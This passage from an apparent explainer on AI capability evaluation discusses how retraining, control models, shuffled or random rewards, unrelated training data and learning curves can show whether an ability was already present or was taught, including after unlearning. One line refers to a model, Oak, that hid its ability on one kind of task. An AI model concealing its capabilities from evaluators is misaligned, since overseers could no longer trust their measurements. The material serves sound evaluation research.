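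There is no such control for the other three datasets, because Llama 3 had learned those facts in pretraining. This matters most for WMDP, because O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of its biology questions right, and a model could learn this rule from 628 questions. If the original model scored 60%, a model that knew no biology but followed the rule would have a recovery rate of 77%. The filtered questions may have fewer cues of this kind. The length rule also can't explain the result for Years, where every option is a four-digit number.

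Small mistakes in the data can also change the result. In an early version of the birthday dataset, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining recovered the information after unlearning. Once Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicate names, retraining recovered little after two of the three unlearning methods.

It isn't clear whether those two methods removed the birthdays or hid them too well for retraining to recover. Deeb and Roger tested retraining on a harder case by making a model hide some people's birthdays while still giving others'. They taught the birthdays to the first half of the model's layers and applied unlearning only to the second half, so the information should have remained. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. But they expect retraining could fail if a model hid each fact in a different place. Recovering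 facts through retraining is therefore strong evidence that the model had them, but failing to recover them is much weaker evidence that it didn't.

### Subtracting the gain of a model that lacks the ability

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their method doesn't cover skills. Coding is hard to divide into independent parts, because practice on one program helps with the next. In the database example, all 400 questions require SQL, so with any choice of T and V, training would teach the model something useful for the test.

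An evaluator can still use the idea behind the birthday control. Train a second model that is known to lack the ability on the same examples, and subtract its gain:

gain from existing ability ≈ (gain of the tested model) − (gain of the control model)

| Model | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| Control model | 25 | 35 | 10 |

In this made-up example, training adds 10 points even to a model without the ability, so the other 30 points probably depend on something the tested model already had. With 200 independent questions, the standard error would be three or four points for each gain and about five for the difference between the two gains, so the 30 points could plausibly be anything from 20 to 40.

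The subtraction assumes that training teaches both models equally well. If the control model is smaller, it may have gained only 10 points because it learns slowly. A control of the right size might have gained 28, which would leave 12 points to attribute to existing ability.

Comparing models with the same starting score isn't enough to tell whether training brought out an ability or taught it. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2, an openly documented model. Two of them scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%. The checkpoint that reached 55% may have had more hidden ability, or it may have been better prepared to learn arithmetic. The difference between the two gains doesn't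 show which explanation is right.

The amount of training also matters. If both models train until they score 90%, the control has learned the whole ability, and subtracting its gain leaves almost nothing, even if the tested model already had that ability before training. It is therefore better to compare the gains after a few examples as well as at the end of training.

A well-matched control has the same size, design and pretraining as the tested model, except for the material that teaches the ability. O'Brien and colleagues came close to this by pretraining models with and without filtering out biology documents. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, made matched controls for small models by continuing their pretraining on text with invented facts, then repeating this without some of the facts. Retraining a control from the same starting point still changed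 the loss on one fact in ten by more than about 0.93, a factor of 2.5 in probability. An evaluator should therefore train several controls if possible.

If a control model is too expensive, an evaluator can test facts with control items, which cost less. Yang and Yeung compare facts that a model may have retained with invented facts that it never saw. An evaluator could add invented birthdays to a test of real ones and subtract the gain on the invented birthdays from the gain on the real ones. This avoids having to match two models, but the invented items have to look like the real ones. Using many invented items helps because it lowers the smallest possible p-value in a rank test. With four real facts, that minimum is 1/70 for four invented facts and 1/4,845 for 16.

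### Shuffled answers

An evaluator can also keep the model the same and change the training data, for example by pairing each training question with another question's answer. These pairs still show the format, subject and usual length of an answer, but not which answer is right. If the model gains 25 points from training on the mismatched pairs and 30 from the correct ones, only about 5 of the 30 points depended on the right answers.

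Donoway and colleagues explain why random labels teach almost nothing that generalises. Their measure, excess description length, is

EDL = sum of (ℓᵢ − L) over all training examples

where ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example i just before training on it, and L is the final model's average loss on new examples. Suppose the answers are yes or no, so that guessing costs one bit per question. If the answers are coin flips, the model's loss is one bit per question during training and still one bit afterwards, so the sum is about zero. If the model guesses the first three answers and knows all the rest, the sum is three bits. If it learns gradually over 300 questions, with an average excess of half a bit, the sum is 150 bits.

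A flat score after shuffled training is harder to interpret, because training on wrong answers can damage a model's ability. Deeb and Roger tested such training as one of their unlearning methods. The shuffled run may therefore have brought out some ability and then suppressed it.

### Unrelated training data

Training on unrelated material helps distinguish ability that was brought out from ability that was taught. If a model's score on a database task rises after training on history essays, the essays can't have taught the model SQL. The model may have stopped refusing, or started to finish its answers.

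Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), who built the unlearning benchmark BLUR, prepared three training texts that varied in how closely they related to the supposedly forgotten material. For a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books, the closest text was about Harry himself, the next was about wizards and magic in general, and the most distant was Lorem Ipsum, a meaningless Latin filler text. Training on filler text is a useful baseline because it shows how further training affects the score when the text contains nothing about the subject.

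Unrelated data can also restore an ability that a model seemed to have lost. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained tiny two-layer networks to recognise several patterns in their inputs, erased one pattern and fine-tuned the networks again. The table shows how many networks recovered the pattern within 60 epochs, and the median number of epochs they needed.

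| How the researchers erased the pattern | After training on the erased pattern | After training only on other patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the loss on the pattern | 100%, 7 epochs | 46%, 37 epochs |
| Subtracting the parameter changes that strengthen it | 100%, 10 epochs | 83%, 14 epochs |
| Training a student network on the other patterns | 100%, 17 epochs | 0% |

The first two methods left the parameters close to their original values, and further training on other patterns moved them back in almost exactly the direction they had come from. The student network had learned only the other patterns, so it had nothing to recover. A network counted as recovered if it recognised 80% of true cases, a measure that doesn't penalise false alarms. Results from such small networks also may not apply to language models, but they do show that a rise in score after unrelated training can come from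 a specific ability that is still in the parameters. If the score stays flat, the ability may be absent or the training material too distant to bring it out, as with Oak, the model that hid its ability on only one kind of task.

### Learning curves

A model that already has an ability should need fewer examples to show it than a model that has to learn it. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) tested this with models that wrote short stories. After fine-tuning apparently deleted their ability to model stories with a twist, the models learned it again from fewer examples than a pretrained control model needed, and ended with a lower loss.

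Deeb and Roger object to using relearning speed as a measure, because there is no reliable baseline for what counts as fast. If a model shows a skill after training on 20 examples, it may already have had the skill, or the skill may be easy to learn. Donoway and colleagues add that a single example can rule out many possible rules, and some of the early gain may come only from learning the answer format. A steep learning curve is therefore good evidence of existing ability only if a matched control's curve is much flatter.

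The evaluator could fine-tune both models on 5, 20, 100 and 500 examples, repeating the smaller sizes with several random samples. It helps to show both models the required format first, using examples from another subject, so that the learning curves mostly reflect the tested ability.

### When training brings out memorised test answers

All these methods can misclassify memorised answers as skill. If the test was in a model's pretraining data, fine-tuning on other questions may make the model more likely to give the answers it memorised. A control model without those answers won't gain as much, so the subtraction will count them as existing ability. This may be right for a test of factual knowledge, but a model can remember the answer to a maths problem without being able to solve it.

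Earlier research had found that reinforcement learning could raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random, which seemed to show hidden mathematical ability. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reproduced this gain using a coin toss to decide each answer's reward, but Llama 3.1 gained little or got worse.

They then gave the models only the first 60% of each question. LiveMathBench, the comparison test, is a newer set of maths problems.

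| Model and test | Rest of the question reproduced exactly (%) | Right answer given (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6 | 53.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LiveMathBench | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Qwen can't have worked out the missing words of half the questions, so it must have seen much of MATH-500 in training.

Wu and colleagues also suggest how random rewards could bring out memorised answers. In the training method they used, the random pushes on a token cancel out on average unless its probability has moved by more than a fifth since the model made its attempts, in which case the method pushes it back. A token at 50% can move that far in either direction, so the corrections balance, but a token at 85% can only fall that far, because rising by a fifth would take it to 102%. Its corrections are all upward,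 so tokens that are already likely, such as those in a memorised answer, tend to become likelier.

To rule out contamination, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates random arithmetic problems, which Qwen can't have seen. They trained on 700 problems and held out 300, once with 5-step calculations and once with 10-step calculations. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved Qwen's results, beyond the best of its 16 attempts before this training. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. They conclude that contamination was the main reason for the gains on MATH-500.

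The partial-question test is convincing evidence of memorisation, but the arithmetic experiment is a less convincing control. Its long decimal calculations are quite unlike MATH-500's word problems, and its rewards depended on how close the answer was, while MATH-500 answers were marked right or wrong. Either difference might explain why random rewards failed on the new problems. Memorisation also doesn't explain all of the MATH-500 gain. Qwen's base model scored much lower when questions came in the official chat format, and training partly made up for this. An evaluator should try several formats before training, since a low starting score can make the gain look too large.

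### Later evidence on random rewards

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, support the memorisation account. In Qwen trained with such rewards, they found a group of middle layers that seemed to trigger the memorised answers. Strengthening or weakening certain neurons there raised or lowered the effect. Training also led Qwen to assign a higher probability to MATH-500 answers but a lower probability to the text as a whole. They didn't find this pattern in Llama or OLMo.

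Qwen's score on LiveMathBench rose slightly as well, though it showed no sign of having memorised the benchmark. It improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues suggest that training may have improved the format of the answers and brought out some existing ability.

Mao and colleagues provide stronger evidence that memorised answers aren't the whole explanation. They tested OLMo 2 checkpoints on newly generated arithmetic problems, so no test answer could have been in the pretraining data. One checkpoint from mid-training, a later stage with more task-focused material, started at 13.5% and gained 26.8 points on average from random rewards. Four of its eight runs reached 59.0% to 77.5%. But across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints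 gained more than 10 points on average.

Mao and colleagues also replaced every training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. One checkpoint's score rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, it never scored above 23%. The model can hardly have learned arithmetic from training material without any maths problems, so the instruction probably helped bring out skills from earlier training. They acknowledge that the change could be superficial, such as a more reliable way of producing answers.

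The 68.5% result is the best of 32 runs, and choosing it requires knowing the correct answers. That choice supplies at most five bits of information (2⁵ = 32), far too little to teach arithmetic, so the result is still good evidence of existing ability. The average gain better indicates what an evaluator can expect from one run.

A run with random rewards can serve as another control for reinforcement learning. If random rewards raise the score, they can't have done so by teaching the model which answers are right. If only correct rewards raise it, the ability may be new, or the model may have needed feedback to favour right answers it already gave occasionally. At a late pretraining checkpoint, Mao and colleagues measured an average gain of 79.5 points from correct rewards and 4.3 from random ones. These figures alone don't show how much of the difference was new skill.

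A gain from random rewards can still come from memory, so the evaluator has to check for memorised test items separately. Suppose the model in the chemistry example can complete 40 of the 200 questions when given their first halves. Training raises its score on those 40 from 30% to 90%, and on the other 160 from 30% to 55%. The overall score rises by 32 points to 62%, but the gain on questions the model can't recite is only 25 points. Some of that gain may also come from memory, because a model can remember an answer without being able to recite the question. Questions written after the model's training ended would be a safer test.
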